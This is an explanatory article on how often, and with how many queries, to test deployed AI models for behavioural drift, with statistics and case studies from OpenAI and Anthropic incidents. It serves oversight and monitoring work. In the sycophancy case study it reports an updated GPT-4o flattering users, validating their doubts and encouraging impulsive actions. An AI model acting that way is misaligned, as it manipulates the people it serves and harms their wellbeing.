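# How Often to Sample Deployed AI Models to Detect Behavioural Drift

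## What drift is and why the sampling interval matters

Behavioural drift is a real change over time in how a deployed AI model responds to the same inputs, whatever the cause. Developers who build products on a model and regulators who approve it usually cannot inspect it, so they have to send it questions, score the answers and repeat the test later. Each score depends partly on chance, so they must decide both how often to test and how many questions to ask each time. Testing rarely can leave a change unnoticed for months, but testing often costs money, and if each test is kept small to save money, the scores vary widely even when the model has stayed the same. Much of the theory comes from engineers in factory quality control and economists who study market prices, who faced versions of this problem long before anyone deployed a language model.

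### The layers behind a model's name

A large language model is an AI system that reads and writes text. It calculates how likely each next word is using its weights, which are billions of numbers set during training. Users reach the model through an app such as ChatGPT or through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. An API request contains a fixed model name and the user's text. The app or the developer usually adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before that text. Serving software then assigns the request to a machine, runs the model, uses the resulting probabilities to choose the words of the answer, and may screen the result for safety. Each of these layers can change while the model name stays the same.

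The weights behind a model name can change because some names are only pointers. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), the company released a version under the API name "chat-latest" on 28 May 2026 and replaced it on 24 June, 6 August and 7 October, after 27, 43 and 62 days. ChatGPT users received the May release as an update to GPT-5.5 Instant, a name they already had, according to OpenAI's release notes (2026). Google sends an email two weeks before it changes the model behind a name such as "gemini-flash-latest", and for most finished products it recommends "stable" names, which it says "usually don't change". Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* promises that the weights behind a model ID never change and that an updated version gets a new ID.

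A model's instructions can change while its ID stays the same. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the company periodically revises the system prompt in its apps, though these revisions do not affect the API. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (2026), Simon Willison, a programmer who archives the published prompts, pointed to models whose instructions changed without a new version number. Claude Haiku 4.5's changed once, three months after its first prompt, and Claude Opus 4's changed twice. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) contains two prompts for the same model, dated 30 October and 9 November. Reading these pages cannot replace testing, because Anthropic publishes only one version of the prompt for each current model and uses others in many chats.

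The serving software changes too. Anthropic says it may update the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic (the step that draws each word), and that such an update is the most likely cause when a stable model ID starts to behave differently. Routing can also substitute one model for another. A user who selects Claude Fable 5.2 in the Claude app may get an answer from Claude Opus 5 if a safeguard flags the question. Bugs can also change behaviour. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026, and three days later fixed an image-encoding bug that had degraded their understanding of pictures. It advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations.

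Providers do not announce every change to their models. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) queried 189 API endpoints (an endpoint is one model at one provider) every hour for more than four months. They flagged 37 suspected changes, about 0.86 per endpoint per year of tracking. They also asked four of the providers about earlier suspected changes. Two did not answer and two declined to share details, though one of the latter, Nebius AI, said that it makes changes regularly. The rate is therefore an unconfirmed estimate, and it excludes small shifts, which the researchers deliberately filtered out. They also describe three incidents in 2025 in which the chatbot Grok answered users of the platform X under a modified system prompt. Its maker, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

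### A change in the model and a change in the questions

A score can fall without a change in any of these layers. If users of a tutoring app ask harder questions before exams, the share of correct answers drops even though the model has not changed.

Research on concept drift has long distinguished changes in P(X), the distribution of inputs, from changes in P(y|X), the distribution of outcomes given an input. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) collects the many competing names for these changes, including covariate shift or virtual drift for a change in P(X) alone and real concept drift for a change in P(y|X). In that literature, y is usually the correct answer, so real drift means that the relationship between inputs and correct answers has changed and a fixed model is out of date. In behavioural drift, y is the model's own answer, and the model itself changes. *An Auditing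 Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) formalises this by scoring answers to prompts from a given source between 0 and 1 for a behaviour such as toxicity. It defines a shift as a difference between the original model's distribution of scores and the current model's.

Testers usually hold the inputs constant with a frozen panel, a fixed set of questions that they repeat in every test. A difference in scores then cannot come from a difference in questions. However, a panel reveals only changes that affect the model's answers to its questions, so a panel of text questions would have missed the image bug in GPT-6 Sol.

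### Scores, noise and the basic terms

Even with a frozen panel, a score is not the behaviour itself. The simplest description of what a tester sees is

observed score at time t = true behaviour at time t + noise.

True behaviour here means the average score the model would get if the tester could repeat the panel endlessly under the conditions at that moment. Drift is a change in true behaviour, but the tester sees only the sum of true behaviour and the other terms.

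Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly, and the panel has 100 questions. The standard error, the typical distance between the observed score and the true rate, is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) = 0.049, or 4.9 percentage points. About 95% of scores will fall between 50% and 70%. The difference between two scores is noisier because both scores vary, and its standard error is 4.9 × √2, or 6.9 points. An unchanged model will therefore produce two scores at least ten points apart about one time in six, so a score of 65% one week and 55% the next is weak evidence that anything changed. Four times as many questions would halve the standard error. This calculation assumes that every question is equally hard and that answers vary independently. Real panels depart from both assumptions, and some noise affects all the answers in a test at once.

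A few terms make the choices easier to state:

- A run is one execution of the test set at one time, and the run size is the number of queries the tester sends in it.
- The cadence is how often runs take place. The sampling interval is the time between two runs.
- A false alarm is an alarm that goes off when nothing has changed.
- The detection delay is the time from the start of a real change to the alarm.

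More frequent runs can shorten the detection delay, but they also create more chances for a false alarm. If an alarm rule has a 5% probability of a false alarm at each run, and the runs are independent, a year of weekly runs has a 93% probability of producing at least one. Richter and colleagues say this is why testers who check repeatedly need methods designed for repeated checks.

### Three shapes of change

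How much the sampling interval matters depends on how the drift unfolds. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2010) argues that a designer cannot choose a strategy for coping with drift without assuming something about its type. Later papers mostly list four types, which *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) defines as sudden, gradual, incremental and recurrent. A tester who sees only a series of scores needs to consider only three shapes of drift.

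A lasting step is a sudden change that persists, such as when a provider points a model name at new weights. Every run after the change is another chance to detect it. If the step comes at a random moment between runs, the wait for the next run averages half the sampling interval. If each run then catches the step with probability p, independently of the others, the average detection delay is the sampling interval multiplied by (1/p − 1/2). With weekly runs, the average delay is 3.5 days if every run catches the step and 10.5 days if each run has a 50% chance of catching it. Larger runs raise p and more frequent runs shorten the interval. Both reduce the delay but use more queries.

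A slow slide consists of many changes too small to notice one by one. The coding company Cursor, for example, has described training its Composer model on live use, with a new checkpoint (a saved set of weights) every five hours. A model that loses half a point a week will be down ten points after twenty weeks, but two neighbouring runs of 100 questions will almost never reveal the loss against a standard error of 6.9 points. The tester has to compare against a fixed starting point or add up evidence over many runs. A phased rollout can look the same from outside, because the average score slides as the new system takes over a growing share of requests. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) classes this separately as gradual drift, because the old and new systems coexist during the transition.

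The third shape is a fault that comes and goes. A fault that starts at a random moment and lasts three days has a 3/7 chance of coinciding with a weekly run, and a 1/30 chance of coinciding with a run made every 90 days. Making the runs larger doesn't help if none of them falls within those three days.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

The best-known early measurement of drift in a commercial language model covered only two points in time. By the summer of 2023, many users believed that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March, had become worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4, the two dated versions that OpenAI then offered through its API, and did the same for the older GPT-3.5. One of its eight tasks asked the models whether a number was prime and told them to think step by step. On 1,000 numbers, half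 of them prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The June GPT-4 mostly skipped the reasoning, and the average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4.

Noise cannot explain a fall of 33 points, because with 1,000 questions the standard error of the difference is about 2 points. Noise could explain GPT-4's rise from 24.6% to 27.2% on another task, a set of 467 visual puzzles, because that gain is smaller than one standard error. Chen and colleagues also measured noise directly for one task, an opinion survey, by running it twice on each version of GPT-3.5. The two March runs differed on 2.8% of answers and the two June runs on 7.0%, while 27% of answers differed between the versions.

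The first version of the study tested GPT-4 only on prime numbers. Its accuracy on 500 of them fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University objected in AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that such a test could not distinguish skill from a habit of saying yes. They tried 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes greater than 30. The March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite", so the June version scored very badly on the primes and very well on the composites. They argued that the model's behaviour had changed but its capability had not, because neither version was really checking for divisors.

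Chen and colleagues then added 500 composites, and the reported fall from 84% to 51% comes from that revised test. Replying to a reader in the comments at AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor said the revision, dated 1 August, was a response to their critique. It fixes the
problem of testing only primes, but resolves only part of the argument about skill. Chen and colleagues drew the new composites uniformly from the numbers between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two thirds of the composites in that range end in an even digit or a 5. A rule that called those numbers composite and all others prime would score about 84% on this test. The March GPT-4 got 98% of the primes and 70% of the composites right, which is close to what the rule would achieve, although that does not prove the model used it. In a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) still saw no evidence of lost capability.

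Both sides of the disagreement accept that behaviour changed a great deal, and AI as Normal Technology warned that such changes can break software built on the API. The disagreement therefore matters less than it seems for someone monitoring a deployed model, but it does affect the design of a panel of test questions. If all the questions have the same correct answer, a shift in the model's guessing habits will look like a large loss or gain in ability.

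The comparison provides much less evidence about when and how GPT-4 changed. Chauvin and colleagues point out that the two versions were explicitly different. Both were available at once, so anyone could have queried them on the same day. The three months are the gap between two releases, and the scores cannot show whether either version drifted while its name stayed fixed, or whether OpenAI reached the June behaviour in one revision or several.

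A tester who had tested the model under a single undated name, once in March and once in June, would have known even less. The same two scores could come from a sudden drop on any day in between, a gradual decline across the whole period, or a fault active on the day of the June run. Repeating the June run a few days later would help to expose a short fault. Telling a sudden drop from a gradual decline would have taken runs in April and May, each large enough to distinguish a partial fall from noise.

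## Deciding which changes the schedule must catch

No practical schedule can catch every change. Before choosing how often to sample, a tester has to decide how large a change matters, how long it might last and what share of requests it might affect. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises setting the size that matters before seeing any results, and distinguishing statistical significance from engineering importance. With enough queries, a tester can detect a fall of a tenth of a point that no user would notice. Anthropic and OpenAI have published dates and some measurements for several incidents in 2025 and 2026, which a tester can use as realistic targets.

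### How long the change lasts

In March and April 2026 many users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing and editing software, had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes:

- On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model thinks, from high to medium. It reversed this on 7 April.
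- On 26 March it began clearing the model's earlier reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug repeated the clearing at every later turn, so the model kept losing the reasons for its own earlier steps. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.
- On 16 April it added a system prompt instruction that limited the model to 25 words between actions and, for most tasks, 100 words in its final response. It removed the instruction on 20 April.

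The changes were live for 34, 15 and 4 days. If a change starts at a random moment, the chance that at least one run coincides with it is its duration divided by the sampling interval, capped at 1. Weekly runs therefore had a 4/7 (57%) chance of coinciding with the length limit.

| Change in Claude Code | Days live | Weekly runs | Runs every 30 days | Runs every 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower reasoning effort | 34 | certain | certain | 38% |
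| Repeated clearing of reasoning | 15 | certain | 50% | 17% |
| Length limit | 4 | 57% | 13% | 4% |

A run made while a change is in effect can still miss it. If each run has an 80% chance of detecting the length limit, a weekly schedule catches it with probability 0.57 × 0.8, or 46%. Daily runs of the same size would have four chances to detect it and would catch it more than 99% of the time, but would use seven times as many queries.

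The changes ended after users complained and Anthropic investigated, and would probably have lasted longer without the complaints. Anthropic began looking into reports in early March but at first could not easily distinguish them from normal variation in user feedback. A schedule is most useful if it raises an alarm before users complain, or while their complaints are still ambiguous.

None of the three changes affected the API, so a frozen panel sent through the API would have found nothing, however often it ran. Even inside Claude Code, a panel of single questions would have missed the clearing bug, which appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour. Anthropic's own staff missed the bug partly because an unrelated change to how reasoning was displayed hid it in most command-line sessions. Anthropic had already found in internal tests that lowering the reasoning effort slightly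 reduced intelligence and greatly shortened waits, but it misjudged whether users would accept the change.

### How large the change is

Anthropic tested the length limit for several weeks before release and saw no regressions in the evaluations it ran. During the later investigation, it removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and tested the models more widely than before. One test linked the length limit to a 3% drop in the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7.

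The standard formula for comparing two success rates gives the run size needed to find such a drop:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of queries in each of the before and after samples, and p₁ and p₂ are the two true success rates. The value z₁ depends on the false-alarm probability, and z₂ depends on the power, which is the probability of detecting a real change. For a two-sided test with a 5% false-alarm probability and 80% power, z₁ is 1.96 and z₂ is 0.84, so the first factor is 7.85. Solving the formula for the difference between p₁ and p₂ gives the minimum detectable effect, which is the smallest change the test detects at a given power and false-alarm probability.

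Detecting a ten-point fall from a baseline of 60% takes about 385 queries in each of the two samples compared. A three-point fall takes about 4,200 per sample, and a one-point fall about 38,000. The smallest fall that a panel of 100 questions, asked once before and once after, can reliably detect is about 19 points. Anthropic does not specify whether its 3% drop was in percentage points or relative to the earlier score. If it was relative, the fall from 60% would be 1.8 points, and detecting it would take about 11,700 queries per sample.

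Differences quoted in press coverage need the same check. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) cites tests by the security company Veracode in which Claude Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, compared with 51% for the older Opus 4.1. Telling those two rates apart would take about 39,000 tasks for each model.

A frozen panel can reduce these numbers. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a version of the formula for two models that answer the same questions. Subtracting one model's score from the other's on each question cancels part of the variation in difficulty between questions. In monitoring, an unchanged model has the same chance of answering each question correctly both times, so this variation cancels completely and only the randomness of the answers remains. The panel saves a third of the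 queries if the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0% and 100% across its questions, and none if every question is equally hard.

One of Miller's worked examples gives 969 as the number of questions needed to detect a three-point difference, but the correct number is 727. Miller uses 1/9 for the variance of the difference between two sets of scores. When each set has a variance of 1/12 and their correlation is 0.5, the variance of the difference is 1/12. The same error affects the example that *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* repeats, in which ten answers per question instead of one reduce the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. The correct figures are 12.9 and 6.8.

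Small panels cannot reliably detect small changes. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) compares pass/fail results on 60 tasks under two conditions, counting only the tasks whose result changes as evidence. Significance at the 5% level requires at least six changes in the same direction. If improvements and declines were equally likely, six changes would all go the same way 3% of the time, and five would do so 6% of the time. Six tasks out of 60 is ten percentage points, which the paper gives as the minimum detectable effect. That figure is optimistic, because a true ten-point improvement would change six or more tasks only about 56% of the time, even if no task got worse.

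Tests of AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, often report one score for a whole benchmark, so *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) measures sample size in complete runs instead of queries. In its experiments, the standard deviation of scores between runs ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. At the median, the usual formula gives 36 runs on each side of the comparison to detect a one-point difference and 9 to detect a two-point difference.

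All these figures assume that the queries are independent. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) argues that repeated queries to one model are not independent observations from a population, and that power calculations which ignore this are wrong. Both it and NIST AI 800-3, a report on the statistics of AI evaluation, recommend simulating the planned test with a statistical model that allows for the dependence. The simple formula also leaves out run noise, which all the queries in a run share. A tester should therefore treat the formula's results as rough minimums and, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* suggests, measure the variance in a pilot and add a margin.

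### How many requests it touches

Anthropic's faults in August and September 2025 were harder to measure because they affected only some requests. From 5 August, a routing error sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for a forthcoming version that could read much longer texts. According to Anthropic's postmortem of 17 September 2025, the error initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August increased the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August, a figure also reported in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September.

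Two other faults overlapped with this one. A configuration error on servers that use Google's TPU chips occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, or obvious syntax errors into code. It affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 from 25 to 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September. A compiler bug sometimes made the software discard the most probable next word. It affected Claude Haiku 3.5 from 26 August to 5 September, according to the incident log in Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025).

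When a fault touches only some requests, the unaffected answers dilute its effect on the average score:

fall in average score = share of requests affected × fall on those requests.

Halving the share of misrouted requests roughly quadruples the number of queries needed, because the sample-size formula divides by the square of the difference. Suppose the routing error lowered performance on each misrouted request by 30 points from a 60% baseline. The 30-point figure is illustrative, because Anthropic did not publish the loss per request.

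| Share of requests affected | Fall in average score | Queries a side |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30 points | about 40 |
| 16% | 4.8 points | about 1,660 |
| 0.8% | 0.24 points | about 650,000 |
| 0.18% | 0.054 points | about 13 million |

The last row is the peak share on Bedrock, the Amazon cloud service through which some customers use Claude. The share on Google's equivalent, Vertex AI, stayed below 0.0004%. A tester on either platform had almost no chance of finding the error from average scores, and a tester on Anthropic's own API had a reasonable chance only near the peak. The 16% figure is for a single hour, and a weekly run has a 1 in 168 chance of starting in that hour.

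Averages also don't show how unevenly a fault affects users. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during the routing error had at least one message misrouted. Routing was "sticky", so once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up messages were likely to go there too. As a result, some users had consistently bad sessions while others noticed nothing. A tester who asks 100 questions in one long conversation could get every answer from the same server, which is much weaker evidence about the whole service than answers from 100 separate conversations.

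Anthropic's evaluations missed the degradation, which the company attributes partly to Claude's ability to recover from isolated mistakes (quoted in Willison, 2025). A model that recovers from a stray character and completes the task still passes a test that scores only the final result. The company also concluded that it had relied too much on noisy evaluations. Each fault had different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, and privacy controls limited engineers' access to the conversations where the problems appeared.

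Two of Anthropic's responses address dilution more directly than a larger panel would. It developed evaluations that more reliably distinguish working implementations from broken ones, and it promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. A provider can go further and test each group of servers separately, which outside testers usually cannot do because they cannot choose the server. In the example above, about 40 queries a side sent directly to the faulty servers would detect the fault as well as 650,000 sent through the normal router.

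Operators can catch some faults with far fewer queries by counting a specific symptom instead of tracking the average score. Anthropic, for example, added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process. A working model almost never puts Thai characters into an English answer about arithmetic, so a single case is strong evidence of a fault. If a fault produces such characters in one answer in 1,000, about 3,000 queries give a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Finding the same fault through the average score would take millions of queries, because the average would fall by less than a tenth of a percentage point even if every affected answer were wrong.

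### Rare behaviours and behaviours without a score

Detecting a change takes more queries when the old model already showed the rare behaviour occasionally. Suppose a model gives harmful advice in 0.1% of answers and a change doubles the rate to 0.2%. A single harmful answer is weak evidence of the change, since the old model also produced them. Telling the two rates apart takes about 23,500 queries to each version at the same 5% false-alarm probability and 80% power. In general, detecting a doubling of a small rate r takes about 23.5/r queries per version, so a behaviour ten times rarer needs ten times as many.

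For a lasting change of this kind, how often the tester samples matters much less than the total number of queries. A tester who sends 1,000 queries a week needs about 24 weeks after the change to collect 23,500, whether in weekly batches or in daily batches of 143. The tester can also raise the rate of the behaviour by choosing questions more likely to provoke it.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example. From GPT-5.1 onwards, the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins and similar creatures in their metaphors. The habit grew subtly across versions, and no failing evaluation revealed it. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reports that a safety researcher asked OpenAI to include the word "goblin" in an investigation of verbal tics, and OpenAI found that its use had risen by 175%.

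The increase was concentrated in one setting. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that a personality called "Nerdy" produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, about 27 times its share. A behaviour that occurs in 0.1% of all answers and is equally concentrated would occur in about 2.7% of answers in that setting. Detecting a doubling there would take about 830 queries a side instead of 23,500. However, the tester has to know which setting to sample, and often learns this from user reports or from people who read the answers.

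Sampling more often does not help detect drift in a behaviour that nobody scores. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and made it markedly more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that pre-release evaluations generally looked good, and that the small group of users who tried the model in a controlled comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the evaluations used to approve releases tracked sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update.

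The rollout started on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI considered the problem clear, and that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday 28 April it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. A panel of mathematics questions would probably not have revealed the problem, however often a tester ran it. A small panel scored for sycophancy could have done so. For example, if the share of sycophantic answers rose from 10% to 20%, about 200 queries before the change and 200 after would be enough to detect the increase.

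OpenAI has since committed to testing for sycophancy before release. A provider knows when it will change a model, so it can test at each change rather than on a fixed schedule. Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to introduce riskier changes gradually. During a gradual release, the provider can compare users who have the new version with users who do not, which an outside tester cannot do. Outside testers may not know a release is under way. For example, OpenAI expected the GPT-4o update to be subtle and did not proactively announce it.

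### What late and false alarms cost

The harm from detecting a change late depends mainly on how many people use the model and what they use it for. When OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company also acknowledged safety concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour. For Claude Code, the harm was mostly commercial. Nolan describes weeks of complaints and users who said they had cancelled their subscriptions, and Anthropic reset the usage limits of all subscribers. A company that uses a model to sort its internal email would lose much less from a week's delay.

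False alarms take up staff time and can lead to unnecessary changes. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause of the clearing bug, and investigating a fault that doesn't exist could take as long, because there is no cause to find. In September 2025, Anthropic rolled back its new word-selection code for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although it had not managed to reproduce the compiler bug on that model.

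A rough calculation shows how to weigh false alarms against detection delay when choosing how often to test. Suppose each run has a 5% probability of a false alarm and always detects a real change. Weekly runs then produce an average of 2.6 false alarms a year, and daily runs about 18. Daily runs also cut the average wait for the next run from 3.5 days to half a day, so they detect each real change three days sooner. At the rate Chauvin and colleagues estimated, 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year, this prevents about 2.6 days of undetected change a year but adds almost 16 false alarms. Daily runs are therefore worthwhile only if a day of undetected change is worse than about six false alarms, even before counting the price of the extra queries. A stricter alarm threshold would reduce false alarms but require larger runs to keep the same chance of detection.

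### Where a higher cadence helps

Sampling more often helps most with changes that affect most answers, greatly shift a score the tester already tracks, and may disappear within days. Detecting a 30-point fall that affects every request takes only about 40 queries in each sample being compared, so a tester could run that check daily with about 1,200 queries a month. A weekly run of 280 queries would use almost as many and still miss three in seven of the faults that last four days.

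To detect a small or diluted change, the tester needs more queries while the change is active, however they are divided among runs. The routing error stayed near 0.8% for 24 days, so detecting it in that time from the average score would have taken about 27,000 queries a day, plus a baseline of the same total size. Few outside testers could justify that expense. They would do better to look for symptoms that a working model almost never produces. For rare harmful behaviour, questions chosen to provoke it can save more queries than any change of schedule. To detect faults confined to one product or to long idle sessions, the tester first has to reproduce those conditions.

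## Measuring the noise before setting the interval

A tester who knows how large a change matters still has to measure how much scores vary when nothing has changed. Query noise is random variation between answers to the same question, and it averages out as a run includes more queries. All the queries in a run share the same run noise, so adding queries does not reduce it. A tester who mistakes run noise for query noise will think large runs are more precise than they are.

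### Where the noise comes from

Most query noise comes from deliberate random sampling. A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a raw score z, and the serving software draws one token with probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is a setting called the temperature. The software makes new draws for each answer, so the noise in one answer is independent of the noise in the next.

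At a temperature of zero the software always picks the highest-scoring token, so identical requests should get identical answers. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why they often do not. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size can change the order in which it adds numbers. The batch size depends on how many people are using the service, so the same request gets slightly different token scores at different times. If two tokens are almost tied, the difference can change which one the model picks, and that choice affects the rest of the answer. The same thing happens on other kinds of chip, according to a passage that Willison (2025) quotes.

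A summary on OpenAI's developer forum, also titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, describes an experiment in which 1,000 identical requests at temperature zero produced 80 different answers. With software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers matched, but the test workload took 42 seconds instead of 26. An outside tester cannot install such software on a provider's servers.

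*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that changing the number or version of graphics chips can also change a model's answers, and even its accuracy. Reasoning models are especially sensitive, because a rounding difference in an early token can change the rest of a long chain of thought.

Rounding differences mostly behave like extra query noise, since they push different answers in different directions. Chauvin and colleagues consider them far smaller than the noise from random token choice whenever the temperature is above zero. They become run noise when they shift a whole run the same way, for example if every query goes to machines that run the model at lower precision. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) says the company routes requests by geography, spare capacity and chip type. A short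 run from one computer may therefore reach only part of the system.

The time of day could also produce run noise, because a provider under heavy load might save computing power by shortening prompts or switching to a cheaper version of the model. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that hosted open-weight models received the fewest requests between 6 and 8 a.m. and the most between 3 and 4 p.m. In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) gave a fixed version of GPT-4o the same physics problem ten times every three hours from 5 August to 31 October 2025, and scored each of the 6,930 answers from 0 to 1. They found no long-term drift, but they reported cycles consistent with daily and weekly rhythms. These cycles accounted for 20.3% of the variance in the ten-answer averages and spanned 14 percentage points from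 peak to trough.

The evidence for these cycles is weaker than it looks. Individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.26, so query noise alone would give the averages a variance of about 0.26²/10, or 0.0068. The reported strengths of the six cycles add up to 0.0014. If that is 20.3% of the total variance, the total is 0.0069, which leaves room for run noise with a standard deviation of only about 0.01. Real cycles of the reported strength would have raised the total to about 0.008. Testing dozens of frequencies at the 95% level will also produce several peaks by chance, unless the threshold is adjusted for the number of frequencies.

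A tester can still guard against a daily cycle simply by running at the same hour each time. Any daily effect then becomes a constant offset that cancels when the tester compares runs. However, runs at 2 a.m. don't show how the service behaves at 3 p.m.

Some panels need a second AI model to grade free-text answers, and a change in the grader moves every score even if the tested model is the same. *Before Blaming the Model, Check Whether the Whole Task Moved*, from Fronset, which sells an API that chooses between models, reports that several models' scores fell by an identical 0.07 on one task after 16 October 2026. Among them was Claude Opus 5.5, which fell to 8.14. A grader change could produce this pattern, and separate changes at separate companies would be unlikely to match so closely, although Fronset does not know the cause. It recommends subtracting the shared movement from each model's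 change. Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6 Flash fell by 0.13 on that task, so only 0.06 of the fall is evidence about that model.

A change to the grader affects every later run, so averaging over those runs does not remove its effect. The tester needs to store every answer and regrade the old ones whenever the grader changes. Regrading also prevents a corrected answer key from creating an artificial jump in the scores.

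Ambiguous answer keys add noise even if nobody edits them. Suppose the key to a question about a book's author accepts "J. R. R. Tolkien" but not "Tolkien". If a model gives each form half the time, the question produces as much query noise as a pass-or-fail question can. That noise averages out, but if the model later gives only the short form, the score falls even though the model still identifies the author correctly.

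The choice of questions also adds noise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, distinguishes prediction noise, which arises when a model answers the same question differently, from data noise, which arises from the particular set of questions drawn. A frozen panel removes data noise from comparisons over time, but only for the questions on the panel. If the panel score falls by five points, the model has probably become worse on those questions, but its loss on similar questions could be larger or smaller. Adding new questions narrows that uncertainty, but asking the same ones more often does not.

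Lowering the temperature does not avoid this trade-off. Wang found that, on a test of reasoning about code, prediction noise was larger at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise was larger at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. A low temperature therefore makes a frozen panel more repeatable without making its result more general. It may also differ from the temperature at which people use the model.

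### Why larger runs stop helping

If the two kinds of noise are independent of each other, their variances add:

variance of a run's score = query variance / run size + run-noise variance.

For pass-or-fail questions, the query variance is the average of p(1 − p) over the panel, where p is the model's chance of passing each question. If the model has a 60% chance of passing each question, the query variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Suppose run noise has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, which is a variance of 0.02² = 0.0004.

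| Run size | Variance from query noise | Variance from run noise | Standard error of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0024 | 0.0004 | 5.3 points |
| 600 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 | 2.8 points |
| 1,000 | 0.00024 | 0.0004 | 2.5 points |
| 10,000 | 0.000024 | 0.0004 | 2.1 points |

Going from 100 to 1,000 queries cuts the variance from 0.0028 to 0.00064, a factor of 4.4 rather than 10. Beyond 600 queries, run noise makes up most of the variance, and no run size brings the standard error below 2 points.

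This also limits how small a change a tester can detect. With one run before a change and one after, the standard error of the difference cannot fall below 2 × √2, or 2.8 points. At a 5% false-alarm probability and 80% power, the minimum detectable effect is 2.8 times the standard error, or about 7.9 points, even with millions of queries. Such a comparison would usually miss a three-point fall like the one Anthropic may have found in Claude Code. Splitting the same queries over more runs can average out run noise too, but only if the noise differs from one run to the next.

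### Repeating runs to measure the noise

The tester can estimate both variances by repeating the panel during a period with no known changes. These calibration runs should use the same settings as the planned schedule and cover the same hours and days of the week. Twenty runs in one afternoon would miss any day-to-day noise.

Asking each question at least twice within a run gives an estimate of the query variance. With two answers to each pass-or-fail question, the estimate is half the share of questions on which the answers disagree. If 48% of the pairs disagree, the estimate is 0.24.

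A tester might be tempted to skip the repeated questions and use only the spread of the run scores. Wang shows how inefficient that is for measuring query noise. In a simulation with 100 questions and five runs, the estimate from the five scores had about 500 times the variance of the estimate from individual questions. The simulation has no run noise, however. When run noise is present, it widens the spread of the run scores but not the disagreement between answers within a run, so the tester can find it by subtraction:

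run-noise variance = variance of the run scores − query variance / run size.

Suppose that the scores from twenty runs of 1,000 queries have a variance of 0.00064. Subtracting 0.24/1,000 leaves a run-noise variance of 0.0004, or a standard deviation of 2 points. A variance estimated from twenty runs has a standard error of about a third of its value, so the true run noise could be anything from almost nothing to nearly 3 points. With runs of 100 queries, the calibration would be close to useless because the standard error would be about twice the run-noise variance. The subtraction can also give a negative number, which means the run noise is too small for these runs to measure.

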